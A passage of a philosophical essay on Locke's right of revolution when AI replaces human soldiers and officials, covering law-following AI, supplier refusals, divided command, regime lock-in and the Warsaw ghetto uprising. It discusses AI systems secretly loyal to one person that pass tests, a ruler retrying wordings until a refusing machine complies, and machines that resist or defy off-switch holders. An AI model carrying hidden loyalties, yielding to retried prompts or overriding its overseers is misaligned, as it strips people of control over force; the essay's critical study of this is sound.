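The second premise is truer of some jobs than of others. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its scenarios required AI far more capable than any that existed. AI has since advanced a great deal, particularly at computer work, so a ruler could probably automate a tax office sooner than an infantry regiment.

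Forethought observes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. A ruler with cheap AI clerks could examine the tax returns of everyone who donated to the opposition and prosecute each of them for some small mistake. He wouldn't need to dismiss any officials or ask them to do anything improper.

Some work loses its value when a machine does it, so a ruler who needs people's approval as well as their labour still has to get that approval from people. James II wanted the clergy to lend their authority to his declaration by reading it aloud, and an AI system could not have done that even if it had read the declaration in every church in England.

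China has gone further than most countries with automated surveillance, but it still uses many people for political control, including the neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations that Carrozza and colleagues mention. AI seems to be changing who does the work, however. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. A desk officer who matches faces to names never stands in front of a crowd, so he may find it easier to obey than a patrolman who might see a relative there.

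Physical force is harder to automate. Both armies in the Ukraine war came to rely heavily on drones, but they still needed people to build, launch and repair them, and infantry to hold ground. To control a city, police also have to search houses, guard prisoners and clear streets without destroying what the ruler wants to keep. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but the lower cost won't help a ruler much until the robots can do this work.

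Killing people is easier to automate than arresting them. Machines would be most useful to a ruler for carrying out a massacre, the order his soldiers are most likely to refuse. He could leave people in charge of traffic, prisons and patrols and still remove the refusal that has mattered most.

### Whose orders the machines would obey

Military AI need not be built to obey one man. Forethought expects strong pressure to make it follow the law, but doubts that this will be enough. In one of its scenarios, a country in a tense rivalry rushes to buy robot soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

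Locke's officers owed obedience only to lawful orders, so they had to judge which orders were lawful. The designers of a machine built on this principle would have to decide how it should act in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what the law requires. If the machine defers to the president, it is no check on him. If it judges for itself, software becomes the answer to Locke's question of who shall be judge, and many people who distrust presidents would not want that either.

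A ruler might also find that his machines don't reliably obey him. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, sometimes work around their instructions, and people find ways to use AI systems for purposes their makers forbid. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that had been misusing the company's Claude models. If people can misuse a company's models despite its efforts to keep them out, they could also misuse a dictator's models.

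Someone might deliberately turn a ruler's AI forces against him. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to himself, and that they might pass every test before the army bought them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that automated armies could make coups more likely, because a plotter could take them over through a hidden flaw, a disloyal insider or a cyberattack. The ruler would then be like the Egyptian sultan whose mamluks killed him, except that his guards would be acting for somebody else.

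In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal philosopher Scott Veitch goes further and thinks AI will make authoritarian states less secure. These states depend on punishing enemies and inspiring loyalty, he argues, and neither works on an autonomous AI agent. The state can't imprison the agent or frighten it into a confession, and the agent can imitate devotion to the party or the nation but can't feel any. It can also copy itself or move across borders, and enemies abroad can attack through the same networks. Meanwhile, many citizens will have lost their jobs to machines and will be angrier.

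Part of this argument is weak, because fear and devotion are ways of getting people to obey, and a ruler who can get obedience without them needs neither. Veitch's case therefore depends on his claim that autonomous systems will develop in ways that no one can predict or correct. The failures of present systems give that claim some support, but they don't show that the problem is permanent.

Even if Veitch is right, the people may gain nothing from their ruler's insecurity. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that his machines will bring him down however he governs, and that abusing his power adds only the 2 per cent chance of a successful revolt. He loses 5 on average if he governs well, but comes out 4 ahead if he abuses his power, because he gains 10 and loses 6. He is in more danger than before, but governing well barely reduces the danger, so it doesn't restrain him. People angry at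 losing their jobs may revolt more often, but when only one revolt in ten succeeds, even constant revolt isn't enough to deter him.

Unreliable machines help the people in one way, because a ruler who doesn't trust his machines will keep human soldiers too, and those soldiers can refuse orders.

### Why rulers would automate, and whom they would need instead

The fourth premise is probably the safest. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a state may automate because it fears falling behind its rivals or wants cheaper, faster administration. It may also want more control, since AI officials that work as intended don't take bribes, build up their own followings or object on grounds of conscience. Forethought adds that a war or an emergency could speed up automation and weaken the usual scrutiny.

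Of the reasons for automating an army, only the wish for control suggests a tyrant. A decent government could do it because its neighbour had. This makes Locke's test hard to apply, because a ruler who wants to be free of his soldiers can give the same reason, perhaps truthfully.

A ruler replacing his army with AI would face one serious danger during the transition, because soldiers who see their replacements arriving have a reason to act against him while they still can. A careful ruler would start by introducing a small automated guard or automating tasks that soldiers dislike.

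The fifth premise is less certain, because AI creates new kinds of dependence. Someone has to supply the chips, run the data centres and repair the robots. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips and other countries have to rent them. The ruler of a small country might therefore depend on a foreign supplier, as Eastern Europe's communist governments depended on the Soviet army, and might fall if the supplier withdrew its support.

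So far, suppliers have not been much of an obstacle. According to Carrozza and colleagues, governments can now buy surveillance systems off the shelf, and China is a leading exporter. China spent decades building the network of people and institutions that its own system relies on, but a government without such a network can now buy parts of the result. For this reason, Carrozza and colleagues worry more about countries sliding towards autocracy than about existing autocracies. A company can cut off a customer it disapproves of, as Anthropic did, but a government that runs a copy of a model on its own computers doesn't need the company's permission.

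Engineers could refuse as well. They are hard to replace, and because there are few of them, they could coordinate as easily as the praetorians did. But a hundred well-paid specialists would also have fewer relatives among the protesters than 100,000 conscripts would, even if they were willing to strike over their pay or a war they thought unjust. The people's safety would depend on the conscience of a group that the ruler can afford to keep happy. Forethought expects the ruler's dependence on engineers to shrink too, once AI can develop AI without human researchers.

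Citizens can use AI too, which may be the best reason to doubt the argument. Voters would struggle to follow a series of lawful steps towards permanent rule over ten years, but an AI system could compare every change to the election rules and explain which party each one helped. It could also advise a small group on its legal rights or on how to avoid informers. Forethought accepts that different groups could keep one another in check if everybody had access to the most powerful AI, but it expects a few companies and officials to keep the best systems for themselves.

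Access to AI alone would not solve the coordination problem. A million people who each learn from a private conversation that their government is cheating them are in the same position as the hundred citizens with their private letters. Someone still has to say it in public, in view of surveillance cameras. Even if people did protest together, the AI that helped them understand the election rules would do little to protect them from armed drones.

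### Losing influence without a tyrant

The ruler discussed so far wants to abuse his power and uses AI to do so safely. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with a future in which nobody wants to abuse power. They argue that governments and economies serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and protest, but also because these systems need people to run. States that needed educated workers built schools, and states that needed willing soldiers and taxpayers had reason to extend political rights. If machines come to do most of the work, the state will have less reason to do either.

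A government could stop depending on its citizens through steps that are each sensible by themselves. A finance ministry automates its tax office to save money, and an army buys robots because a rival has them. Companies replace their workers with AI, so more of the government's income comes from taxes on AI firms and less from taxes on wages. Ministers ask AI systems to draft laws because the laws have become too complicated for anyone else. Elections go on as before, but after some decades voters can no longer withhold anything the government needs, even though nobody planned this.

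Oil states are partly comparable, because they too can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Irwin and colleagues use them to warn that governments funded by AI revenue would lose their reason to care for the public, and say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on subsidies and public jobs for their citizens. Those two countries illustrate a different danger, that a government with its own income can look after people without answering to them. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a government doesn't depend on its taxpayers.

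Locke's standard does not work well when AI replaces soldiers and officials without anyone intending to take power from the people. He expected people to rise when a long train of abuses makes "the design visible to the People" (section 225). In his example, a ship's captain reveals that he is bound for Algiers by repeatedly returning to that course. There is no such design to detect if the people lose power gradually while rulers and officials do their jobs honestly.

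Locke thought rulers could forfeit their power even without bad intentions, by "manifestly" neglecting its purpose. A government that let its people become powerless might be guilty of neglect, but the neglect would hardly be manifest. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that an automated state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Its citizens would have lost their means of correcting the government while they had little to complain about, and Locke expected the majority to act only when it felt the harm.

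A further problem with the restraint claim is that the threat of revolt works only if it changes a ruler's choice. Fear of revolt can stop a king from collecting an illegal tax. But a government that automates its army because its rivals have done so may think it is choosing between a distant risk of revolt and an immediate risk of defeat. If it gave way to protesters, a less scrupulous state might conquer it, and the people would be no better off.

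If there is no tyrant, nobody is trying to stop people from objecting. They can still vote, publish and bargain while the government needs some of what they provide. This makes ordinary politics a better remedy than revolt, but only if they use it early. A later ruler who meant to abuse his power could take over a state that already ran without their help. By the time his intentions were clear enough to justify revolt by Locke's standard, there might be no soldiers or officials left to refuse his orders.

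## What could replace human refusal

Even if a ruler no longer needs human soldiers and officials, the law could make him depend on something else that he doesn't fully control. Researchers and lawmakers have suggested machines that refuse illegal orders, competing suppliers, divided command, closer oversight, and rules that reserve the most sensitive posts for humans. These proposals differ in whom the ruler would have to win over and how easily he could bypass them.

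### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents treat an illegal order as void, as Locke did. The agent would be loyal to the person it works for but would refuse to break the law for him. It would work from the text of the law, which AI models can already read and reason about, so nobody would have to translate statutes into code. The paper contrasts this agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its employer more than it would help him.

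O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a president who is losing her re-election campaign and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have a legal duty to refuse this order, and might also refuse for fear of prison, which an AI agent does not have. Lawsuits against the state are a weak substitute, because governments often have legal immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agents to pass a test of lawfulness before they work in areas such as the army, the police and prisons.

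A ruler whose machines refused only illegal orders would need the law on his side. This is a narrower restraint than human soldiers provide, since people sometimes refuse legal orders too. Such machines would help a governing party with every step of a lawful takeover, from replacing judges to lengthening the assembly's term.

The machine might also obey when it should refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods can't guarantee that an agent will follow the law. A ruler can also test an order on a machine in private, which he can't do with soldiers. If he asks his colonels whether they would fire on parliament, one of them may report him. With a private copy of the machine, he can try one wording after another. If it refuses nine times in ten and each attempt is independent, he has an 88 per cent chance of finding a wording that works within 20 attempts. He can then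 send that wording to every machine of that type in the army.

An AI system's refusals protect people much better if someone outside the ruler's control can see the refused requests. Forethought recommends that AI developers log and review how people use their systems, and set the systems to alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup.

### An order to clear a square

Suppose a president cancels an election and 5,000 people gather lawfully outside parliament to protest. He orders a unit to clear the square by force.

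If the unit is human, perhaps 200 officers have to carry out the order. Some may have relatives in the crowd. A few may refuse openly and others may arrive late or do nothing, and the president can't be sure beforehand how many will obey. The crowd can't be sure either, because police often fire on protesters. But if the officers hold back, everyone in the square sees it, and so do other units that may soon get the same order.

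Machines that obey their commander would clear the square at once, and only the commander could stop them. The president would need the loyalty of one person instead of 200, or of no one if the machines obeyed him directly.

Machines bound by law should refuse a president's order to clear a lawful assembly from a square, so he would have to change either the facts they receive or the law they apply. He might report that the crowd is armed. An officer in the square could see that this was false, and so could a machine with cameras, unless the president's staff controlled the pictures it received. He might also declare an emergency and have his attorney general issue an opinion that the assembly is now illegal. In the United States, the president's interpretations of the law bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require machines to disregard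 one. Machines that accept the opinion will clear the square, but machines that follow their best prediction of what a court would decide may still refuse.

If the president's party had passed a valid law against all protests, the machines would enforce it, while some of the 200 officers might have refused. Machines that follow the law perfectly could therefore be a worse check than an ordinary police force on a tyrant who controls the legislature.

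### Who controls the refusals

Whoever trains a machine decides what it will refuse, and can retrain it later. A ruler who could never persuade 100,000 soldiers to accept a tyranny might need only a few engineers to change the machines that replaced them. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but still expects the safeguards to help. This is partly because a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, and partly because some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance.

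Safeguards would be harder to remove if everyone could see the ruler removing them. Forethought suggests that developers take a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training, store it in several safe places, and regularly check that the model still matches. If the courts and the opposition could run this check on the government's machines, a mismatch would alert the country much as a cancelled election does. The ruler's obvious response would be to exempt military systems on national security grounds, and citizens should probably treat a demand for such an exemption as a warning.

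A ruler who can change the law does not need to retrain the machines. Designers could bind machines to the constitution as well as to ordinary statutes, so the ruler would have more to change, but a party with a large enough majority can amend many constitutions. Designers could also train machines to refuse any law that destroys the people's liberties, but the machines would then judge whether the legislators had kept their trust, and Locke gave that judgement to the people.

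Even ordinary legal doubts raise the question of who should judge. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an AI agent rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might act on eccentric conclusions. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide. But many disputes about executive power never reach a court, and a single ruling by one trial judge might change the behaviour of every government AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

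Forethought sees a danger in relying fully on any court or committee. Today, the army would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed all the powers of government, but if the army consisted of machines that always deferred to the court, the judges could stage a coup. Forethought also considers having machines follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, but this would give those people too much power, because they might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text. It most firmly recommends testing the machines beforehand on a huge range of strange and controversial cases. This would prevent some disasters, but people would still have to decide the right answer in each case.

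Kant's objection to letting anyone judge the head of state is much stronger against machines that enforce the law against a sitting president than against Locke, because Locke's people act only after the government has dissolved, while the machines act while it still exists.

### Refusing an order and resisting a ruler

A machine refuses when it declines to carry out an order. It resists when it acts against the person who gave the order, perhaps by locking him out of the army's computers or helping his opponents arrest him. O'Keefe and colleagues ask for agents that refuse, but many people who want the same would be alarmed by machines that resist.

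One reason is that a machine does more harm by wrongly deposing a president than by wrongly refusing his order. If it wrongly refuses to clear a square, he can send human police, but a machine that wrongly deposes him has overthrown a lawful government, and every copy of it might make the same mistake on the same day.

People would also find it hard to distinguish a machine built to resist tyrants from a disloyal one. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with one of Forethought's researchers, Davidson encourages employees of AI companies to blow the whistle if their systems are becoming loyal to particular people. But he is nervous about an employee secretly training a system to prevent such loyalties, because this so closely resembles planting a secret loyalty. Anyone who discovered the hidden training would have to take the employee's word for its purpose. Forethought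 also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the machine's judgement. A machine built to defy a tyrant might also defy the people holding the switch if it judged them to be on his side.

Locke argues that the people may judge their rulers because they appointed them as trustees. A machine appointed nobody, and the government does not hold power in trust for it, so it lacks that basis for judging them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the main innovation of law-following AI as a legal status that gives agents duties without the full rights of persons. An agent with that status could have a duty to refuse an illegal order but no right to appeal to heaven.

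The distinction is less clear in practice. A machine that reports an illegal order to a court does more than refuse, although it leaves the decision to people. If machines ran the whole government and all refused at once, the ruler would fall as surely as if they had attacked him. A refusal in the middle of a battle could also get soldiers killed, a possibility that became important in an American lawsuit in 2026.

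### Suppliers that refuse

The lawsuit concerned Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the Pentagon demanded to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After months of negotiation failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security risk under two different laws.

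Two courts then reached opposite results. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority cited Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

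Hegseth's warning is a serious objection to machines that refuse orders in combat, but it may not fit this dispute well. The commentator thezvi argued in *Anthropic and the Department of War* that the company's limits were contractual terms of use, not restrictions built into the model's code. If that is right, the limits could not have made a drone stop in mid-air.

A government that needs a company's AI depends on the company's consent, but only while it has no other supplier. Google, for example, made its own deal with the military. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight, which he thought Google could have used as a counteroffer.

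Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers to guard against machines secretly loyal to the head of one company. Using several suppliers reduces this risk, provided they don't all rely on AI from the same developer. But it also makes it easier for a ruler to replace a company that refuses him, so it may leave the country less safe from its ruler.

Suppliers could avoid this problem if they all refused the same things. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that researchers at AI companies make individual pledges not to support certain uses, and enforce them with boycotts. The ruler would then depend on a group of skilled people who had already agreed when to refuse. Legislation would bind all suppliers, including those whose employees had pledged nothing. After Anthropic's refusal, Max Tegmark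 argued in Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026) that people's basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy. He asked lawmakers to put the limits into law.

### Divided command and shared access

A ruler could also depend on colleagues who share control of the machines. Forethought proposes that nobody should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. An army could put small groups of machines under many junior officers, so that a general could use them only through those officers. Or several officials could have to approve any large operation, and perhaps a court could veto an unlawful one.

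Suppose five officials must all approve an order, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing an illegal one. All five will approve an illegal order only 17 per cent of the time. If the ruler replaces them with loyalists who each have a 5 per cent chance of refusing, that rises to 77 per cent. Extra signatures therefore do little good if the ruler chooses who signs. They work better if some of the officials answer to a court or the opposition and the ruler can't dismiss them. However, an army that needs five signatures may react too slowly to an attack.

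Shared access to AI would reduce the ruler's advantage without making him need anyone. Forethought wants legislators from every major party, auditors and usually the public to have AI systems for planning and strategy as good as the head of state's. The opposition could then find a legal loophole before the ruler used it. Forethought would not share weapons design this way, but would have several government bodies supervise it. Shared access is therefore most useful against a slow takeover through the law and would do little for protesters in the square.

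### Legislative oversight

A legislature can make a ruler depend on it for money and for legal permission to use AI, but its members first have to know what he is doing. Forethought wants American agencies to log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Under its proposals, software would flag suspicious behaviour to a special court or a congressional committee. Congress's auditors would be better able to inspect national security systems, and national security whistleblowers would be freer to talk to Congress. In some ways machines should be easier to supervise than officials, because they automatically create records that other AI systems can search.

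This oversight would be difficult today because much of the work is secret, legislators often lack the expertise to judge it, and contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any data about how the government uses their systems. Even with full records, a committee run by the ruler's own party might ignore what it found.

The United States has few binding rules to inspect against. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the government could rescind it at any time. Congress considered firmer rules in 2026. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's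 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Panel approval does not make the rules law, and in October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong limits in the bill.

### Keeping people in key posts

The most direct way to preserve human refusal is to keep people in the jobs where it matters. thezvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for keeping humans involved in decisions to kill partly because a person might refuse an illegal order or report it. Forethought cites South Korea's 2024 martial law crisis, during which several commanders refused orders.

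Forethought tentatively suggests a ban on AI weapons firing on a country's own citizens, leaving only human soldiers to deal with an uprising. The president who wanted to clear the square by force would then have to send people. The rule would also be easy to check, because everyone can see an armed robot in the street, even if citizens disagree about whether an emergency decree is lawful.

A law that only requires a human somewhere in the process would achieve much less. An official who approves a hundred computer-generated targets an hour has too little time to judge each one. If 20 operators replace 10,000 soldiers, the ruler has to find only 20 people who will obey him. To preserve the restraint that human refusal placed on rulers, the law would have to require enough people that he couldn't handpick them all, and put them where they could see what they were doing and stop it.

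Governments would object to giving up the benefits of AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of broad bans on their use in government, because the public would lose better services, officials may need AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals might not limit their own use. These are good reasons to automate a tax office or the defence of computer networks. They are much weaker reasons to automate the policing of demonstrations, where a foreign army could not take advantage of a slow response. A country could automate its air defences and still use human officers to police protests.

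The hardest problem is that autonomous weapons built for foreign wars would spend most of their time at home, where a ruler could order thousands of them into the capital. Forethought suggests geofencing, a technical limit on where a weapon will operate. But somebody has to be able to move the boundary when an enemy invades, and the ruler will want that power.

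## Whether the right survives when resistance cannot succeed

Suppose the safeguards fail and a ruler has machines that can put down any revolt. His subjects may still have a right of revolution even though a revolt would fail, just as the owner of a stolen horse still owns it when the thief is too strong to fight. Whether they keep this right matters because they need to know if they owe the ruler anything and if fighting him anyway would be wrong.

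### A liberty to revolt and permission to revolt

Sreenivasan gives these two questions different answers. A government's legitimacy normally gives its citizens a duty not to overthrow it. Once the government becomes a tyranny, that duty lapses, and they have a liberty to revolt. But revolt is permissible, all things considered, only if nothing else makes it wrong, such as a great loss of life for little gain.

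Sreenivasan takes the other conditions from just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when a state may go to war. A war must have a just cause, be a last resort, do more good than harm, and have a reasonable prospect of success. Tyranny supplies only the just cause. A lone dissident under a tyranny therefore has a liberty to revolt, but Sreenivasan thinks it would be wrong to use it because the revolt is certain to fail. A minority of voters that included most citizens of fighting age might have both the liberty to revolt and permission to use it.

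Sreenivasan accepts that a liberty nobody may use makes no difference to whether the dissident should revolt, but he keeps it because it bears on whether the government is legitimate. If the liberty depended on the chance of winning, a tyrant could restore his subjects' duty not to overthrow him by buying better weapons. Locke wrote in section 222 that people whose rulers try to enslave them are "absolved from any farther obedience", without requiring that they be strong enough to win. A clerk who warns a family that the police are coming does not wrong such a regime, however secure it is.

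Sreenivasan says that Locke's theory deals almost entirely with just cause, and so can't establish that even a majority has full permission to revolt. This is mostly right, but in section 176 Locke required a right "worth the trouble and cost of the appeal", and people can hardly judge that without asking how likely a revolt is to succeed. He never said how likely success had to be.

### The requirement of a prospect of success

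The requirement that a war have a reasonable prospect of success came late to just war theory. The online journal Public Discourse traces it to the Spanish thinker Francisco Suárez, who held that a sovereign should be "morally certain of victory", because otherwise he risks harming his state more than the war could benefit it. Modern versions are weaker. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, takes a reasonable prospect to mean one that is "not very low", and notes that international law does not include the requirement. According to Lawfare's *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?*, revisionists think it is morally wrong to fight a war that is unlikely to succeed, even in self-defence, while traditionalists think the chance of success is a matter of prudence for governments.

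Lang, writing about Ukraine's defence against Russia, says the requirement is troubling because it seems to make resistance less acceptable the stronger the aggressor is, and it gives aggressors a reason to become too strong to resist. He still thinks it has some merit. Soldiers fight because their commanders order them to, and a government should not sacrifice their lives for nothing. Civilians die too, and a hopeless defence may kill more of them.

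These reasons apply differently to a revolution. Many rebels are volunteers who choose to risk their own lives. But their neighbours may be in more danger than civilians in an ordinary war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that revolutions are often more violent than wars between states, partly because rebels force reluctant people to join and the regime responds in kind. Success is also harder to achieve, because rebels who defeat the regime may still be unable to keep order.

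Suppose 200 volunteers have a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing a tyrant, and he will kill 2,000 villagers in reprisal if they fail. The volunteers can accept the danger only on their own behalf, not the villagers'. Locke would rightly blame the tyrant for the reprisals, but the volunteers would still have to consider the villagers' deaths before they began.

### The Warsaw ghetto uprising

The success requirement gives its worst results when the victims are going to die anyway. In April 1943 Jews in the Warsaw ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the death camp at Treblinka. They knew they would almost certainly die, and one of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth 2022) quotes the philosopher Daniel Statman, who points out that under a strict success requirement they had no right of self-defence to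 kill Germans. Statman and Hereth both find this conclusion shocking.

Statman's solution is that the fighters were defending their honour and succeeded, because resisting was enough to affirm it. Hereth objects that if Jews who did not fight lost their honour, the theory insults the victims, but if they kept it, violence was not necessary to defend it, and defensive violence has to be necessary.

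*Futile Resistance as Protest* (Flanigan 2023) argues that hopeless resistance can be a way of rejecting a wrong when words are too weak, even if it defends nothing. One of Flanigan's examples is Frederick Douglass, who, while enslaved, told the slave breaker Edward Covey that he meant to resist "come what might". Douglass won the fight, but Flanigan thinks he would have been justified even if he had lost. Such protest must be proportionate to the wrong and directed at those responsible.

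Another, simpler defence of the uprising is that the success requirement exists to stop people from wasting lives, and the Germans meant to murder everyone in the ghetto whether or not they fought. *Moral considerations relating to criticism of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* examines several rabbis who nevertheless criticised it on moral and ideological grounds. An uprising could still cause additional deaths if it took away somebody's chance of hiding or escaping.

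Most tyrannies don't kill everyone who submits, so a doomed revolt against them does much more harm than submission. Under Flanigan's argument, a man may strike the officer who is beating him, but he may not start a war that brings reprisals on his village. The success requirement therefore seems much more convincing as a limit on the risks rebels impose on other people than as a rule against victims defending themselves.

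A failed revolt might still help other people by making rulers more cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests counting this benefit where the threat of revolution is the best available way to enforce good government. Flanigan reports, however, that most theorists do not think deterrence can justify futile resistance. Deterrence would be an especially poor justification if machines put down the revolt quickly, because other rulers would learn that they had little to fear.

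### Patience and the descendants' appeal

In section 176, Locke considered people who can't win. A robber breaks into a man's house, holds a dagger to his throat and makes him sign away his estate. The man could go to court, but the judges may refuse him justice, or he may be crippled and unable to get there. If God has taken away every remedy, Locke wrote, "there is nothing left but patience". But the robber gets no title to the estate, and the man's son or grandson may go back to court until he recovers it. A conquered people has no court, so its children may repeat the appeal to heaven instead.

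The patience Locke described is not consent, because he held in section 186 that promises extracted by force do not bind. A people that submits to force therefore gives up none of its rights. He also did not forbid a hopeless fight. He was describing what remains when a person has no means of acting, much as he predicted in section 208 that a few oppressed men would seldom fight.

Locke's example in section 192 was the Christians of Greece, then under Ottoman rule. He thought nobody could doubt that they had the right to throw it off "whenever they have a power to do it". The Ottomans had conquered most of Greece in the fifteenth century. On Locke's account, the Greeks who rose in 1821, more than 130 years after he wrote, were using a right that their ancestors had never lost. They won their independence with the help of the British, French and Russian navies.

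This is little comfort to the generations who die waiting, but it matters if a chance to succeed eventually comes. If each generation has a 10 per cent chance of winning, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 generations succeeds. If each generation's chance is only 0.1 per cent, that figure falls to 2 per cent.

### Regimes that could make themselves permanent

Locke wrote in section 224 that the "change, weakness and accidents of human affairs" seldom take long to supply an opportunity to resist. For example, kings die, their heirs quarrel, and guards go unpaid. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn that AI could remove many of these accidents and allow a regime to last for an extremely long time, which they call lock-in.

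Human supporters change their minds, and their children may not share their loyalties. A regime could instead save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with scriptures and constitutions, which have helped religions and states survive for centuries because people can copy them unchanged. The regime might also use reliable lie detectors to find dissenters, or technology that alters what people want. If one government ruled the whole world, no foreign rival could help rebels.

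Lock-in can occur even when revolution is still possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a stable global tyranny in which a revolution could succeed but is very unlikely to. Humanity would still have the potential for a good future, but it would have lost most of that future's expected value (its value multiplied by the chance of achieving it). The appeal that Locke left to descendants could lose its worth in the same way. Suppose the first generation has a 10 per cent chance of winning and the regime halves that chance in each later generation. Even if people kept trying forever, the chance that at least one generation would succeed would stay below 19 per cent.

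A regime that altered children to love it would still gain no right to rule. In section 192 Locke held that a conquered people can't be supposed to consent until they are in "a full state of liberty to choose", or at least have laws to which they have freely agreed. The children would not be in that state, however content they were, but they would have no wish to challenge the regime.

There are reasons to doubt the prediction of permanent rule. Veitch thinks autonomous AI creates risks that no regime has yet been able to avoid. A saved model would also become outdated, and the regime would have to make sure that each replacement was loyal too. But even a tyranny that lasted only a century would outlast almost everyone under it, and for them Locke's advice to be patient would amount to advice to give up.

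### The right to prevent tyranny

In section 220, Locke gave people a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, so those who still have time can do better than wait patiently. He called it "rather mockery than relief" to offer people a remedy only after they had lost their old legislative.

A right to prevent tyranny seems to conflict with the rest of Locke's theory, in which rulers keep their authority until they forfeit it. Locke resolved this in the next section, which begins "There is therefore, secondly, another way whereby governments are dissolved". This other way is breach of trust, which legislators commit as soon as they "endeavour" to make themselves masters of the people. The word "therefore" links this to the previous section, because if people need to act before a tyranny is complete, the attempt must be enough to forfeit power. People may then act before the ruler succeeds,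 but only once he has done wrong by making the attempt.

Locke found support in his opponent William Barclay, who had allowed a people to prevent an intended harm "before it be done". In section 239, Locke took this to permit resistance "when tyranny is but in design". Barclay's examples were Nero and Caligula, Roman emperors who he said had planned to destroy their own cities or massacre their leading citizens. He required that a king seriously promote such a design as well as think of it. Locke had set a similar standard for individuals in section 16, where a state of war begins when someone declares, "by word or action", a "sedate settled design" on another person's life.

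The possibility of lock-in strengthens the argument of section 220. Locke let the traveller kill the highwayman because the loss of the traveller's life would be "irreparable" (section 207). People who lost their liberty to an ordinary king could hope that they or their grandchildren would recover it, but losing it to a regime that no later generation could remove would be much more like the traveller's death.

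### Early suspicion and late proof

People have the best chance of stopping a tyranny when they have the least evidence of one. If a president started replacing his guards with robots, for example, he would be easiest to stop at the beginning, when there was the least evidence that he was becoming a tyrant.

| Date | Chance that he is planning a tyranny | Chance that a revolt would succeed | Chance that a revolt now would stop a real tyranny | Lawful remedies |
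|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20% | 60% | 12% | Open |
| Year 5 | 60% | 30% | 18% | Partly closed |
| Year 10 | 95% | 2% | 2% | Closed |

The fourth column multiplies the two before it. A revolt in year 5 is the most likely to stop a real tyranny, but there is still a 40 per cent chance that the president was not planning tyranny. No date in the table gives the people both 90 per cent certainty and an even chance of winning. They reach that certainty in year 10, when they would almost certainly lose, and they have an even chance only in year 1, when he is probably innocent.

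Locke's theory faced this problem before there were machine soldiers, but waiting used to reduce a revolt's chance of success by less. Human soldiers might refuse to fire, so a revolt in year 10 could have had a 40 per cent chance of success instead of 2 per cent. People could therefore wait for proof and still have a reasonable hope of winning.

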